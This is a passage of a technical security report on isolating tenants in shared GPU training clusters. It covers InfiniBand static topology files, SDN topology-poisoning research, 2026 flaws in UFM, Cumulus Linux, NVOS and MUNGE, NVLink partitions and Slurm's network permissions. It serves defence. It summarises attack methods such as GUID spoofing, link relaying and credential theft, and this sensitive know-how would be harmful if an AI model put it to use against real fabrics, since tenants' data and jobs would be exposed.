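| Neighbor GUID | The device at the other end | An adapter with another adapter's GUID |
| Neighbor port | The port number on that device | A cable in the wrong port |
| Neighbor type | Switch, HCA (adapter) or Any | An adapter posing as a switch |
| Link state | Active, No-discover or Disabled | A link that should not be in use |

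The type field helps only if the operator fills it in. In the examples in NVIDIA's *OpenSM Static Topology Configuration REST API*, every line has "Any", which accepts both kinds of device. An operator who copies them gets protection against false GUIDs but not against false switches. (One line also gives the link state as "Activ". NVIDIA doesn't explain how the manager treats a misspelt state, so it is worth checking a file for errors before deploying it.)

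The manager still discovers the fabric in the usual way, but it compares the replies with the file and repeats the comparison during its regular sweeps. According to NVIDIA's *UFM Subnet Manager Default Properties*, two kinds of trap also trigger a "heavy" sweep, which rediscovers the whole fabric. The lighter sweeps mainly look for changes that switches have detected, so an operator should test how soon the manager detects a GUID that changes while the link stays up.

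Oracle's manager immediately disables the link when it finds a mismatch. Suppose B's adapter is plugged into port 12 of its switch and reports a GUID that belongs to A. The file lists B's own GUID at port 12, so the manager disables that port and leaves A's port alone. The result is the same if A's adapter is offline. B can make its adapter report a different GUID, but it would need physical access to change which switch port the cable runs to.

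NVIDIA describes a milder response that the operator can adjust. If the manager discovers a device that is not in the file, it notifies UFM and either ignores or isolates the device. If a listed device is missing, the manager seems to notify UFM and configure the rest of the fabric, though NVIDIA's sentence on this case is incomplete. When several virtual machines share one adapter, each has a virtual GUID that the file does not cover, and UFM needs a separate map from virtual to physical GUIDs.

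The file check is off by default. If an operator has turned it on but the file is missing or empty, the manager goes back to ordinary discovery. Deleting the file therefore removes the check without interrupting any training job, so operators should set an alarm that triggers if the file is missing.

### From the factory to the replacement of failed parts

Oracle's manufacturing teams collect the GUIDs of every switch and server while they test the assembled rack at the factory. Oracle stores the GUIDs in its inventory systems, where the cloud control plane for the rack's region can read them. The control plane combines them with the planned cabling, generates a file with a line for every link and sends it to the subnet manager over a secure channel. It then updates and verifies the file automatically at regular intervals. Oracle says the automation also covers returning and replacing failed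 parts, but does not describe those steps.

The early start matters because no tenant has yet had root on the servers. UFM can also generate a file from the current fabric, which is much less work, but that file records whatever the adapters report that day. If an adapter already has a false GUID, the file will list that GUID as the correct one.

Maintaining the file without automation takes considerable work. If the example cluster uses 64-port switches, each with 32 ports for adapters and 32 for links to a second layer of switches, it has 1,024 adapter cables and 1,024 cables between switches. In NVIDIA's examples, a cable between switches takes two lines, one from each end, so the file would have 1,024 + 2 × 1,024 = 3,072 lines. Replacing a server and its eight adapters changes 8 lines. Replacing a first-layer switch changes 96 lines, 32 for adapters and 64 for links to other switches.

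A stale file usually fails safely but inconveniently. When a technician replaces a broken adapter, the new one has a different GUID, so the manager refuses to configure it until somebody updates its line in the file. UFM can list adapters whose GUIDs differ from the file, and it can rewrite the file to match the current fabric. Rewriting is risky for the same reason as generating a file from scratch. An administrator who does it to clear an alarm may approve an unauthorized device, so each change should first be checked against a repair ticket and the new part's serial record. The list of replaced adapters leaves out newly added devices, so it cannot be relied on to find unauthorized ones.

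A repair can leave a partition list out of date even when the topology file is correct. If a technician moves a repaired adapter from tenant A's server to another tenant's and updates only the topology file, the adapter's GUID may still be on A's partition list. The adapter's location would match the file, and the subnet manager would give it A's permissions. Whoever updates the topology file should also check the partition lists.

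An altered file is more dangerous than a stale one. UFM's interface lets an administrator replace the whole file or mark a port as disabled, and the manager then reloads the file. An attacker with that access could approve a false GUID, switch off a victim's ports or install an empty file.

### What Ethernet devices announce about themselves

Ethernet switches commonly learn about their neighbours through the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP). Each device regularly sends a short frame out of its ports containing its identifier, the port number and how long the information remains valid. The device at the other end of the cable stores this information and doesn't forward the frame. Operators can use the stored information to find cables plugged into the wrong port. But ordinary LLDP frames carry no proof of who sent them, so they are a poor basis for deciding what a server may reach.

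Processing LLDP frames is itself a risk, because a switch has to interpret whatever the neighbouring device sends. In August 2026, NVIDIA disclosed a buffer overflow in the LLDP program of Cumulus Linux, its operating system for Ethernet switches. An attacker on an adjacent network could send crafted frames without logging in and might be able to run code on the switch, according to the public record reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24184* (2026). The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and the attack is rated as complex.

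A tenant's server plugged into an affected switch would meet the adjacency requirement. On a RoCE cluster, where switches keep tenants apart, code running on a switch might be able to change those boundaries, depending on the LLDP program's privileges. Security NEXT's *NVIDIAのネットワークOSに複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that NVIDIA found the flaw internally.

AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists the fixed versions as 5.16, 5.11.5 and 5.9.5, the last two for customers on long-term support. The public record lists affected versions as running "to" these same numbers, so an administrator could mistake a fixed release for a vulnerable one. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24184* (2026) also recommends turning LLDP off on ports that do not need it and blocking frames from untrusted neighbours. Ports that face tenants' servers are the obvious place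 to start. Other LLDP programs also had flaws in 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-20010* (2026) describes how a crafted frame could make some Cisco switches restart, and NVD's *CVE-2026-46433 Detail* covers a small memory over-read in the open-source program lldpd.

### How attackers have poisoned a controller's map

In a software-defined network, a central controller programs the switches, often through the OpenFlow protocol. Many of these controllers use LLDP packets to map the network. The controller has switch X send a discovery packet out of port 2. The next switch, Y, has no forwarding rule for the packet, so it returns the packet to the controller and reports which port received it. The controller then infers that a cable joins the two ports, although it cannot see what happened to the packet between them.

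Hong, Xu and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Network Visibility in Software-Defined Networks* (2015) that a compromised server could exploit this. All eight open-source controllers they examined were vulnerable. In one attack, the compromised server sent packets using a web server's address. The controller recorded that the web server had moved and directed new visitors to the attacker. In another, compromised servers forged discovery packets or relayed genuine ones between two switches, which created a link that existed only on the controller's map. The controller then recalculated its routes, and traffic between the switches passed through the attacker's machine. A false link could also cut off legitimate users, because controllers shut down ports that seem redundant.

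Hong and colleagues built a defence called TopoGuard. Before it accepts that a server has moved, it checks that the old port went down, and afterwards it checks that the server no longer answers there. It adds a cryptographic code to discovery packets to prevent forgery. It also labels each port as leading to a server or a switch, and raises an alarm if discovery packets arrive from a server's port. Once the cryptographic code was in memory, TopoGuard added about 0.005 milliseconds of processing per discovery packet. But they acknowledged that it could not distinguish a relaying machine that sent no traffic of its own from a cable.

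Three years later, *Effective Topology Tampering Attacks and Defenses in Software-Defined Networks*, by Skowyra, Xu and colleagues, showed two ways to get past TopoGuard. In the first, the attacker makes the controller delete its record that a port leads to a server, after which a relayed link looks legitimate. In the second, the attacker waits for a victim to go offline during a genuine move and claims its address before it reappears. The controller accepted the impostor an average of 549 milliseconds after the victim disconnected, which is shorter than the seconds-long interruption typical when a running virtual machine is moved. The second attack closely resembles the case in which tenant B takes the GUID of an adapter that is under repair.

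Skowyra and colleagues extended TopoGuard to look for suspicious port changes and for links with unusual delays. The extension caught the relayed links in their test network, where ordinary links took 5 milliseconds and the attackers' private link took 10. That result may not carry over to a training fabric, where a fast relay could add far less delay than the noise in their measurements. Oracle puts the delay of an InfiniBand switch at about 500 nanoseconds, while the test measurements sometimes jumped to 12 milliseconds on 5-millisecond links.

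Later work launched the attack from the control plane instead of from servers. *Manipulating OpenFlow Link Discovery Packet Forwarding for Topology Poisoning* (Chen, La Porta and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker controls an application or a secondary controller that is allowed to install forwarding rules. A few such rules send discovery packets on to a different switch, so the uncompromised controller builds a false map of the network. Signing the packets does not help, because the attack does not alter them. On a simulated network of 36 nodes, the false map was 92 per cent similar to the real one, yet it drew over 60 per cent more traffic flows past the eavesdropper. The attack worked on five controllers, and OpenDaylight, one of the affected projects, acknowledged the flaw, which is now listed as CVE-2024-37018.

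No complete fix for faked links was in general use by September 2026. In *Rethinking Software-Defined Networking Link Discovery with Dynamic Randomization*, Chen, Taylor and colleagues (2026) reviewed five controllers and ten discovery protocols and found each vulnerable to at least one way of faking links. They propose discovery packets with random contents that only the controller can interpret, mixed with others that look like normal traffic. Their prototype detected a malicious relay in about 4 seconds on a network of 252 links and used 13 percentage points more processor time. It still depends on the main controller not being compromised.

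None of these experiments involved InfiniBand, whose subnet manager does not use LLDP, but an argument by Skowyra and colleagues applies directly to duplicate GUIDs. A controller that sees two devices with the same identity usually can't tell which is genuine without outside information. If it isolates both, an attacker can use the defence to disable a victim. A static topology file supplies the information needed to tell the devices apart.

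Hong and colleagues rejected fixed records as tedious, prone to error and unsuited to networks where machines move. These objections are weaker in a training cluster, where servers seldom change ports and software can maintain the records.

Authentication at the switch port doesn't fully solve the problem on Ethernet either. Skowyra and colleagues point out that 802.1X checks a device's credentials but does not tie them to its MAC address, the identifier of an Ethernet card. They also changed a MAC address within milliseconds, although Oracle contrasts GUIDs with MAC addresses as if only GUIDs could be changed. Oracle's RoCE design should limit the damage because it ties a server's cluster membership to its switch port. A false address might disrupt other servers in the same cluster but should not move the sender into another tenant's cluster.

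### Poor placement and wrong membership

Schedulers and communication libraries also use topology data, but mostly to make jobs faster. An administrator can give Slurm a file that lists which servers connect to which switches, and Slurm tries to place each job under as few switches as possible. Kubernetes clusters often record the same information as labels on servers. Once a job starts, a library such as NCCL, which handles communication between NVIDIA GPUs, examines the GPUs, NVLink connections and adapters in each server to choose the order in which GPUs pass data.

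If this data is wrong, the job usually runs slowly. With all eight of a server's adapters on one switch, each first-layer switch in the example cluster serves four servers, so tenant A's eight servers could fit under two switches. An outdated file might lead the scheduler to spread them over eight switches, so more of A's traffic would cross the second layer and compete with traffic from other jobs. The fabric would still allow only the same pairs to communicate. A wrong GUID on A's partition list, however, would allow cross-tenant pairs to communicate, and A's job would probably still run at its normal speed.

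| Wrong data | Effect on what the fabric permits | Likely symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler's list of servers and switches | None | Slow jobs |
| Library's map of GPUs and adapters | None | Slow jobs or a failed start |
| GUID on a partition list | Extra pairs, or missing ones | None for extra pairs; failed connections for missing ones |
| Outdated line in the static topology file | Missing pairs | A replaced adapter cannot join |
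| False GUID approved in the static topology file | Extra pairs | Possibly none |

A false link on a controller's map can route permitted traffic through an attacker's machine, even though it does not allow any new pair of devices to communicate. RDMA traffic is normally unencrypted, so the attacker could read it. Topology data used for routing therefore needs the same protection as partition lists.

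Placement data needs that protection too if any software uses it to grant access. For example, a provisioning script might assign partitions by rack, assuming that everything in one rack belongs to one tenant. If the list of racks were out of date, the script would connect two tenants, whereas the same error in Slurm would only slow a job.

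## Securing fabric management software on InfiniBand, Ethernet and NVLink

The subnet manager's keys stop outsiders from giving instructions to adapters and switches, but they don't protect against someone who controls the manager. An intruder on its server can change a partition through the manager, and every device will accept the change as genuine.

NICo's regular comparison may also fail, because NICo learns the state of the fabric from UFM. An intruder who has altered UFM could make it report the correct 64 adapters for tenant A while the subnet manager writes A's partition key into a 65th. Ethernet and NVLink have no M_Keys, but they also depend on management software that can change tenant boundaries.

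### What UFM controls

UFM combines the subnet manager with the tools administrators use to run it. Administrators can use UFM to change partitions and routes, upgrade switch software, and restart or shut down devices. UFM also runs SHARP's aggregation manager by default. NVIDIA's manual describes an optional server agent, and whoever controls UFM can also remotely upgrade adapter firmware and drivers on servers where it is installed.

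Administrators access UFM through a web interface, and other programs access it through a REST API (commands sent as web requests). The web interface uses the same API, so blocking the web pages achieves little if the API remains reachable. A setting determines whether UFM accepts unencrypted connections as well as encrypted ones.

UFM configures the fabric with management datagrams, but it upgrades and reboots switches by connecting to their management ports over SSH or HTTPS. Those connections require switch credentials, which an intruder on the UFM server may also obtain.

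The login to UFM can be much weaker than the keys it protects. NVIDIA's *Infiniband Runbook*, a setup guide for NICo's operators, tells them to replace a published default administrator password. The new password may have as few as four characters, chosen from letters, digits and the underscore. There are 63^4, or about 15.8 million, possible four-character passwords, compared with 1.84 × 10^19 possible M_Keys. Passwords can have up to 30 characters, and there is little reason to use fewer.

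NICo logs in to UFM with either a token or a client certificate. The token in the runbook's example belongs to UFM's administrator account and lasts ten years. The same example allows NICo to assign only 2,048 partition keys, but that limit is set in NICo's configuration, so a thief who used the token directly could presumably change any partition. A certificate is safer because its private key never crosses the network, but the runbook links the certificate to the administrator account too, so a stolen private key would give the same access.

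### The August 2026 flaws in UFM

NVIDIA disclosed five flaws in UFM Enterprise on 25 August 2026. The next day, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) urged administrators to update.

| Flaw | Affected part | Access needed | Possible result | Severity (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24166 | Session management, which uses a hard-coded cryptographic key | Local access to the server, no account | Disclosure of information, higher privileges | 5.1 |
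| CVE-2026-24167 | User management | Adjacent network, administrator account | Code execution, higher privileges, disclosure of information | 6.8 |
| CVE-2026-24168 | API for the IBDiagnet diagnostic tool | Adjacent network, administrator account | Code execution, higher privileges, disclosure of information | 6.8 |
| CVE-2026-24169 | Plugin management API | Adjacent network, low-privileged account | Code execution, higher privileges, disclosure of information | 8.0 |
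| CVE-2026-24170 | Authorization in the web interface | Adjacent network, possibly no account | Code execution, higher privileges | 8.8 |

(The scores for 24167 and 24169 follow from their published ratings for access and impact.)

CVE-2026-24170 is the most serious, but its record is inconsistent about what access an attacker needs. The description, reproduced in stack.watch's *NVIDIA UFM Ent Auth Bypass* (2026), refers to "an authenticated user", while the scoring data in CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24170* (2026) lists the required privileges as none. Operators should plan for the worse case, in which anyone who can reach the web interface may be able to run code on the UFM server.

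stack.watch's *Low-Priv Auth Code Injection in NVIDIA UFM Enterprise Plugin API* (2026) describes CVE-2026-24169, a flaw that could let a low-privileged user inject code with a crafted request. A stolen account created only for viewing dashboards may therefore be as useful to an attacker as an administrator's.

The two flaws that require an administrator account could lead to code execution, according to stack.watch's *NVIDIA UFM Enterprise API command injection (CVE-2026-24167)* (2026) and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24168* (2026). A UFM administrator can already change every partition, but someone who can run code on the server might also copy the key files or alter the logs, which the ordinary interface may not allow.

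Operators cannot normally replace the hard-coded key because it is built into the software. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24166* (2026) includes an automated analysis that assumes an attack over the network, but NVIDIA scored the vulnerability as requiring local access. The records for CVE-2026-24166 and CVE-2026-24168 listed no known exploitation when NVIDIA published them.

CVE-2026-24170 is fixed in version 6.24.1-5 for the general release and in versions 6.23.20-3, 6.19.15 and 6.15.17 for customers on long-term support. UFM had a similar flaw two years earlier. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0130* (2024) describes an authentication failure that an attacker could trigger with a malformed request to the Ethernet management interface.

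### Why tenants may count as adjacent to UFM

Four of the five flaws can be exploited only from an adjacent network. In CVSS, the system behind these scores, that means the attacker must share a local network with the target or be inside the same restricted administrative network, for example through a VPN. An attacker elsewhere on the Internet cannot exploit these four flaws directly, but one who has taken over an administrator's laptop might be able to.

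The UFM server must also be connected to the fabric it manages. UFM will not start without a working IP over InfiniBand (IPoIB) interface, which carries ordinary IP traffic across the fabric. NVIDIA notes that a client on the fabric can use IPoIB to reach UFM's web interface.

The recommended partition settings do not block this path. All 1,024 adapters in the example cluster may still exchange packets with UFM, even as limited members of the default partition. The runbook's sample output shows IPoIB enabled on that partition. If UFM's web server accepts connections from the fabric, a tenant with root would meet the adjacency requirement without using the management network.

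This is an inference from the documented settings, but an operator can test it by trying to open UFM's web page from a tenant's server. If the page loads, the operator should use a firewall on the UFM server to block the web ports on the fabric interface. The SMP firewall in the tenant's adapter blocks only subnet management packets, so it does not prevent this access. NVIDIA says an optional plugin carries UFM's API requests over the InfiniBand fabric. Operators of shared clusters should also avoid this plugin unless they can restrict who uses it.

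### How Ethernet switches admit and separate tenants

RoCE clusters have no subnet manager, so the rules that separate tenants are mainly in the switches. When switches use 802.1X to admit servers, a newly connected server's port accepts only login messages, which the switch relays to an authentication service. The switch opens the port to other traffic once the service approves the server.

On Oracle's RoCE clusters, the cloud control plane then decides which tenant's network the port joins. Ethernet operators commonly separate tenants with virtual LANs (VLANs), groups of ports that switches treat as separate networks. Each frame can carry a number that identifies its VLAN.

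Red Hat's *Configuring Infiniband interfaces for RoCE on Oracle OCI bare metal shapes* tells Oracle's customers to install a helper tool that sets up authentication for the RDMA interface. The tool runs on the tenant's own server, so a tenant with root can alter it, but a tenant who breaks it loses only its own connection.

VLAN enforcement in the switch works even if a tenant fully controls its server. Suppose tenant B replaces its driver, changes its adapter's MAC address and tags its frames with tenant A's VLAN number. The switch uses the configuration of B's port, and a correctly configured port drops frames tagged for a VLAN it does not belong to. To get around this, B would have to change the switch or the control plane's records, and neither is on B's server.

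A host can enforce the boundary safely only if the tenant does not control that host. Oracle's *Exadata Secure RDMA Fabric Isolation* describes database systems in which tenants rent virtual machines and the host enforces the VLAN numbers, so a hostile virtual machine cannot choose its own. An attacker who broke out of the virtual machine and took over the host could change them. On bare metal the tenant controls the host, so something like a DPU that the tenant cannot reconfigure would have to enforce the VLAN numbers instead.

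InfiniBand handles each step differently.

| Step | RoCE, in Oracle's design | InfiniBand |
|---|---|---|
| A server is plugged in | The port accepts only login messages | The subnet manager discovers and configures the adapter without a login |
| The network identifies the server | By its credentials and switch port | By its GUID, and by its switch port if there is a static topology file |
| The operator assigns it to a tenant | By configuring the switch port | By adding its GUIDs to a partition |
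| It sends a packet to another tenant | The switch drops the packet | The switch drops the packet if its checks are on, and the receiving adapter checks too |
| It tries to reach the controller | The control systems are outside the back-end network | The controller is on the fabric and needs keys, firewalls and rate limits |

RoCE is easier to defend against a hostile server, because the server shares no fabric with the controller. InfiniBand has an advantage if an attacker takes over a switch, because the receiving adapter repeats the partition check. Oracle describes no such second check for RoCE, so the security of the switch software matters more with RoCE.

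### Flaws in the switch operating systems

NVIDIA's Ethernet switches run Cumulus Linux, while its newer InfiniBand and NVLink switches run NVOS. Administrators configure both through an interface called NVUE. In February 2026, NVIDIA disclosed three flaws in NVUE. One could let a low-privileged user run an unauthorized command (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-33179*, 2026). The other two could let a user inject a command (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-33180*, 2026; CVELogic, *nvidia cumulus_linux CVE Vulnerabilities (5)*, entry for CVE-2025-33181).

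All three vulnerabilities might give a user higher privileges, and their severity scores are 8.0, 8.0 and 7.3. An attacker needs a login first. The Nixpkgs Security Tracker's *CVE-2025-33180* specifies that the attacker needs a low-privileged account and access from an adjacent network. A tenant should have no account on the switch, but monitoring tools and junior staff often do.

AhnLab's *NVIDIA (License System) Products February 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026) lists 5.14, 5.11.4 and 5.9.4 as the fixed versions of Cumulus Linux, and 25.02.5030, 25.02.4282 and 25.02.2452 as those of NVOS, but it also lists some of these versions as affected. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) lists only earlier versions of Cumulus Linux as vulnerable, which is more plausible.

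Those updates are no longer enough. In August, AhnLab reported another privilege escalation flaw in Cumulus Linux, CVE-2026-24183, alongside the LLDP flaw that can be exploited without a login. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) lists NVOS versions before 25.02.4438 and 25.02.6077 as affected by the August flaws.

On RoCE, an attacker with full control of a first-layer switch could turn off 802.1X, copy the unencrypted RDMA traffic passing through the switch, or move any of its 32 adapter ports to another tenant's VLAN. If tenant B has one server on that switch and tenant A's VLAN already extends to the switch, moving B's eight ports into A's VLAN would create the same 512 cross-tenant pairs as adding B's server to A's InfiniBand partition, without changing anything on A's servers.

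An attacker who took over an InfiniBand switch would probably breach fewer tenant boundaries, because the adapters would still check partitions themselves and M_Keys would still protect the other devices. The attacker could still copy or disrupt traffic passing through the switch.

### Partitions and shared memory on NVLink

NVLink once connected only the GPUs inside one server, but it can now span a rack. NVIDIA's *MNNVL User Guide* describes a rack with 18 compute trays, each holding four GPUs, and nine trays of NVLink switches. A program called the fabric manager configures these switches so that the 72 GPUs can reach one another's memory. In rack systems it runs on the switch trays, outside the servers that tenants rent.

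By default, all 72 GPUs belong to one NVLink partition, so any of them can communicate with any other. If tenant A's eight servers were trays in such a rack, A would have 32 GPUs and other tenants could have the remaining 40. The default partition would let 32 × 40 = 1,280 cross-tenant pairs of GPUs communicate, however well the operator had configured InfiniBand or Ethernet. NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* says that an administrator can create separate "user partitions" to isolate workloads, but that the default partition is sufficient in most cases unless there are strong security requirements. Sharing a rack between tenants clearly creates such requirements.

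GPUs in the same partition still need NVIDIA's Internode Memory Exchange Service (IMEX) to coordinate memory sharing between servers. One server exports a region of GPU memory, another imports it, and the GPUs can then access it over NVLink. NVIDIA says that IMEX runs only on the compute servers, where it works with the GPU driver, and that its instances communicate over an ordinary TCP/IP network.

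An IMEX channel adds a permission for individual users. Crusoe, a cloud provider, describes channels as a GPU driver feature that isolates users' memory within an IMEX domain, the group of participating servers. Each channel appears on the server as a device file, much like the file that controls access to an RDMA adapter.

Slurm and Kubernetes clusters use different software to grant the channels. For Slurm, AWS uses a script that configures IMEX and creates the default channel when a job starts. Jobs using this script must not share servers, because restarting IMEX would disrupt the other jobs there. NVIDIA's *Slurm Workload Management* says operators can run IMEX either all the time or separately for each job. In Kubernetes, a controller makes channels available for jobs to claim, and a plugin on the server puts the claimed channel's device file in the job's container.

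| Permission | Who can create it | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink partition | The cluster administrator, through the fabric manager on the switches | Groups of GPUs |
| IMEX domain | Whoever configures IMEX on the servers | Groups of servers that share memory |
| IMEX channel | Root on the server, often through a Slurm script or Kubernetes plugin | Users within an IMEX domain |

On bare metal, the tenant controls two of these three permissions. NVIDIA's *Getting Started with IMEX* tells administrators to install the service on the compute server or inside a tenant's virtual machine, and Crusoe's instructions tell the customer to list the participating servers in a file. IMEX channels therefore separate only users within the same tenant, as the RDMA device file does. The operator needs an NVLink partition to separate tenants from each other.

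The NVOS bulletins apply to NVLink as well as InfiniBand. AhnLab's August notice lists NVOS for GB300, a rack-scale NVLink system, among the affected products. An attacker who gained full control of a switch tray might reach the fabric manager and merge the tenants' partitions.

### Where to run the managers and what to patch first

NVIDIA recommends a dedicated server for UFM, mainly for performance, but the advice applies equally to security. UFM can now also run on Kubernetes. Anyone with full administrative rights over that cluster could control the fabric, so tenants' jobs should run on a different cluster. The standby server needs the same protection as the active one because it receives copies of UFM's configuration. NVIDIA advises against linking the two servers over IPoIB, since a fabric failure could leave both acting as the active manager.

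On Oracle Linux, UFM can run under a non-root account. This limits what an intruder could do to the server but does little to protect the fabric, because the account must still be able to send management datagrams.

Only administrators and the provisioning system need to reach UFM, and administrators should connect from a small number of protected machines. UFM should accept only encrypted connections, and the operator should remove unused accounts, including those with few privileges. Switch management ports and the 802.1X authentication service need similar restrictions. On NVLink racks, the operator should block tenants from reaching the switch trays' management ports. IMEX services need to reach one another within a tenant but not across tenants.

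The patching order should depend on how much of the fabric a flaw exposes and who can reach it. On an InfiniBand cluster, UFM comes first, because exploiting CVE-2026-24170 may require no account and UFM controls all 1,024 adapters. On RoCE, the Ethernet switches that face tenants come first, because a tenant can reach the August LLDP flaw from its cable without a login. NVLink switches are equally urgent where tenants share a rack, but can wait a little longer if each rack has a single tenant.

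Operators can upgrade UFM directly only from the two previous general releases. A server six releases behind would need three upgrades, so its operator should restrict access to the web interface immediately. Switch updates need a compatibility check. The manual for UFM 6.24.2 lists NVOS 25.02.6007 as the latest version tested with the newest InfiniBand switches, but the August fixes for those switches start at 25.02.6077.

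An operator should try each update on a few servers first, because ordinary bugs in this software can also affect the fabric. NVIDIA fixed a bug that gave adapters a maximum packet size of 2,044 bytes when they joined a partition set to 4,096.

Upgrades can also leave the fabric without an active subnet manager long enough that M_Key leases might expire. Handing control to the standby first avoids most of this risk. If an attacker could have reached UFM before the update, the operator should replace UFM's passwords, tokens and key seeds, since a stolen ten-year token may still work on the patched version.

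## Limiting what schedulers and orchestrators can grant

An attacker can use tenant A's adapters without breaking into UFM. Any program on A's servers that can open an adapter's device file can exchange packets with the rest of A's partition, so anyone who can start jobs there has the access that the operator gave to A. Schedulers decide who can start jobs and on which servers, and on some fabrics they also give each job its own network permission.

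### Why one scheduler for all tenants weakens partitions

Slurm usually doesn't change InfiniBand partitions or VLANs, which causes a problem if one Slurm cluster serves every tenant. For any job to be able to run on any of the 128 servers, all 1,024 adapters have to be in one partition, which allows all 523,776 pairs of adapters to communicate. The fabric then doesn't separate tenants, and RDMA's memory keys are the main protection left between their jobs.

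An operator can avoid this by reserving servers for each tenant and matching the partitions to them, though some servers may then sit idle. Alternatively, a script can move adapters between partitions whenever a job starts. According to SchedMD, Slurm can run scripts as root on the compute servers or under its own account on the controller's server. A script that changes partitions should run on the controller's server, because it needs a login for the fabric's management software, and a user who gained root on a compute server could steal that login. Slurm's configuration manual also warns against enforcing policy in a "TaskProlog", a script that runs under the job owner's account.

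### How Slurm gives a job its own network on Slingshot

Slingshot is HPE's Ethernet-compatible fabric for supercomputers such as El Capitan. Every RDMA message on it carries a virtual network identifier (VNI), a number from 0 to 65,535. *Slingshot Interconnect*, part of the Flux scheduler's documentation, explains that users can send or receive messages with a VNI only if the adapter's driver holds a record that allows it. HPE calls this record a CXI service, and only root can create one.

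Slurm grants a VNI in six steps:

1. The user submits a job. The user may ask for an extra VNI, such as one shared by the whole job, but cannot choose the number. Slurm refuses the request unless an administrator has enabled that option.
2. A job consists of steps, each of which runs one parallel program. For each step that spans several servers, slurmctld takes the next free VNI from its own table, as Nordby's *config.c*, part of the plugin's source code, shows.
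3. The controller includes the VNI in the step's network credential, which Slurm's plugin documentation says the daemon on each server then enables.
4. On each server, a root process called slurmstepd creates a CXI service that lets the job's owner use the VNI.
5. The job's program presents the service's number to the driver and gets direct access to the adapter, which stamps the VNI on every message.
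6. When the step ends, slurmstepd deletes the service. If that fails, it retries up to five times by default, with a one-second pause between attempts.

HPE's fabric manager takes no part in these steps. Slurm contacts it only to set up hardware collectives, in which switches do part of a job's group communication, much as SHARP does on InfiniBand. The controller holds a login to the fabric manager for this purpose, so an attacker who took over the controller might be able to use it. Slurm can also authenticate with certificates, but it verifies the fabric manager's identity only if the administrator supplies a certificate authority file.

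slurmctld assigns the VNIs, and its table must be accurate because two jobs with the same VNI might be able to exchange messages. Slurm assigns the 64,512 numbers in the default range (1,024 to 65,535) in order. At one new step per second, it would reissue a number after about 18 hours, so a service that outlives its job by a few minutes does little harm. Changing the range while jobs are running is riskier. Nordby's code warns that it will lose track of some VNIs but continues. If the administrator later widens the range again, Slurm may treat those numbers as free even if jobs still use them.

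Adapters also come with a default CXI service that lets every user share VNIs 1 and 10. Flux warns that other users can inject messages into applications that rely on it, and HPE recommends turning it off. Administrators might be tempted to loosen the settings when legitimate jobs fail, as in SchedMD's *Ticket 22289* (2025), where a user's request for a VNI on a single-server job failed because the default setting forbids it. SchedMD recommended allowing such VNIs on request, which solved the problem without giving one to every job.

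VNIs separate ordinary users well but are a weak boundary between tenants with root access. Flux describes enforcement at the adapter, where root can create CXI services. A tenant with root could therefore presumably grant itself another job's VNI, unless the switches also restrict which VNIs each port may use.

### The NVLink counterpart

Slurm's NVLink plugin works in a similar way but assigns IMEX channels instead of VNIs. SchedMD's *switch_nvidia_imex.c* shows that slurmctld picks a free channel for each job, or one for each group of servers if the user requests it. The slurmstepd daemon then sets up the channel on each server. There are 2,048 channels by default, and a job waits if none is free.

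The plugin does not contact NVLink's fabric manager, so it cannot create or change the partitions that separate tenants.

SchedMD's documentation and code differ on which steps receive a channel. According to the manual, batch and interactive steps get none because they run on a single server. The code sets up channels for both, with a comment that every step needs access, including these two kinds. An auditor should therefore expect to find a channel in a batch step and not treat it as a sign of misuse.

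### What each part of Slurm can do

Slurm's daemons trust one another, so an attacker who controls one of them may gain much more than that daemon's own privileges.

| Component | What it does | What an attacker who controls it could do |
|---|---|---|
| slurmctld | Queues jobs and allocates servers | Start programs as other users on any server Slurm manages |
| slurmd and slurmstepd | Start and supervise jobs on one server | Control that server and its adapters |
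| slurmdbd | Connects Slurm to the accounting database, which records users, limits and administrators | Change users' limits and privileges |
| MUNGE | Vouches for the identity of whoever sends a request | Impersonate any user |

Slurm's controller, slurmctld, runs as root by default, but the manual recommends using a different account. This change protects the controller's server more than the rest of the cluster, because the compute servers still execute the controller's commands. The manual advises running slurmd, the daemon on each compute server, as root in almost all cases, since it has to start each job under the account of the user who submitted it.

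Slurm has traditionally relied on a separate program, MUNGE, for authentication. When a user submits a job, MUNGE issues a credential that records who created the request and when. It protects the credential with a secret key that all the cluster's servers share. The receiving server checks the credential with the same key, so anyone who obtains the key can impersonate any user. Other cluster software also relies on MUNGE, including some versions of the PBS scheduler (Samuel, 2026, *Munge (used by Slurm and others) CVE*).

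### The MUNGE flaw and the dispute over changing keys

In February 2026, MUNGE's maintainer disclosed a buffer overflow that could let any local user extract key material from the running program. *CVE-2026-25506* (Dunlap, 2026) rates its severity 7.7 out of 10 and lists versions 0.5 to 0.5.17 as vulnerable. Version 0.5.18 fixes it. A researcher at the security firm LEXFO found the flaw during an audit, and Dunlap knew of no attacks using it.

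The MUNGE flaw lets an attacker take on a false identity, which can be root's according to NVD's *CVE-2026-25506 Detail*. Wickberg (2026), who directs Slurm's development at NVIDIA, tells Slurm administrators in *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)* to treat the flaw as if it gave local users root access.

How much of the fabric an attacker can reach depends on how many servers share the key. If tenant A has its own Slurm cluster with its own key, an attacker could reach A's 8 servers and use their 64 adapters. If all tenants share one Slurm cluster, the attacker could reach all 1,024. Neither attack changes an InfiniBand partition. On Slingshot, the attacker's new jobs would receive new VNIs, but a step added to a victim's running job could receive that job's shared VNI if the job has one.

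Dunlap tells sites to schedule maintenance and generate new keys after the update. Wickberg advises against changing the keys if the site updates promptly, because they can't be changed safely while the cluster is running. On a cluster with untrusted users, Dunlap's advice is safer. The flaw dates back to version 0.5, so someone could have copied a key before the disclosure, and a stolen key would still work after the update.

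The update itself does not have to wait for a maintenance window. Several administrators who replied to Wickberg had installed it on running clusters without disrupting jobs. Slurm's built-in alternative to MUNGE, auth/slurm, does not have the flaw, but Wickberg warns that administrators cannot safely switch to it while jobs are running.

### The September 2026 fixes in Slurm

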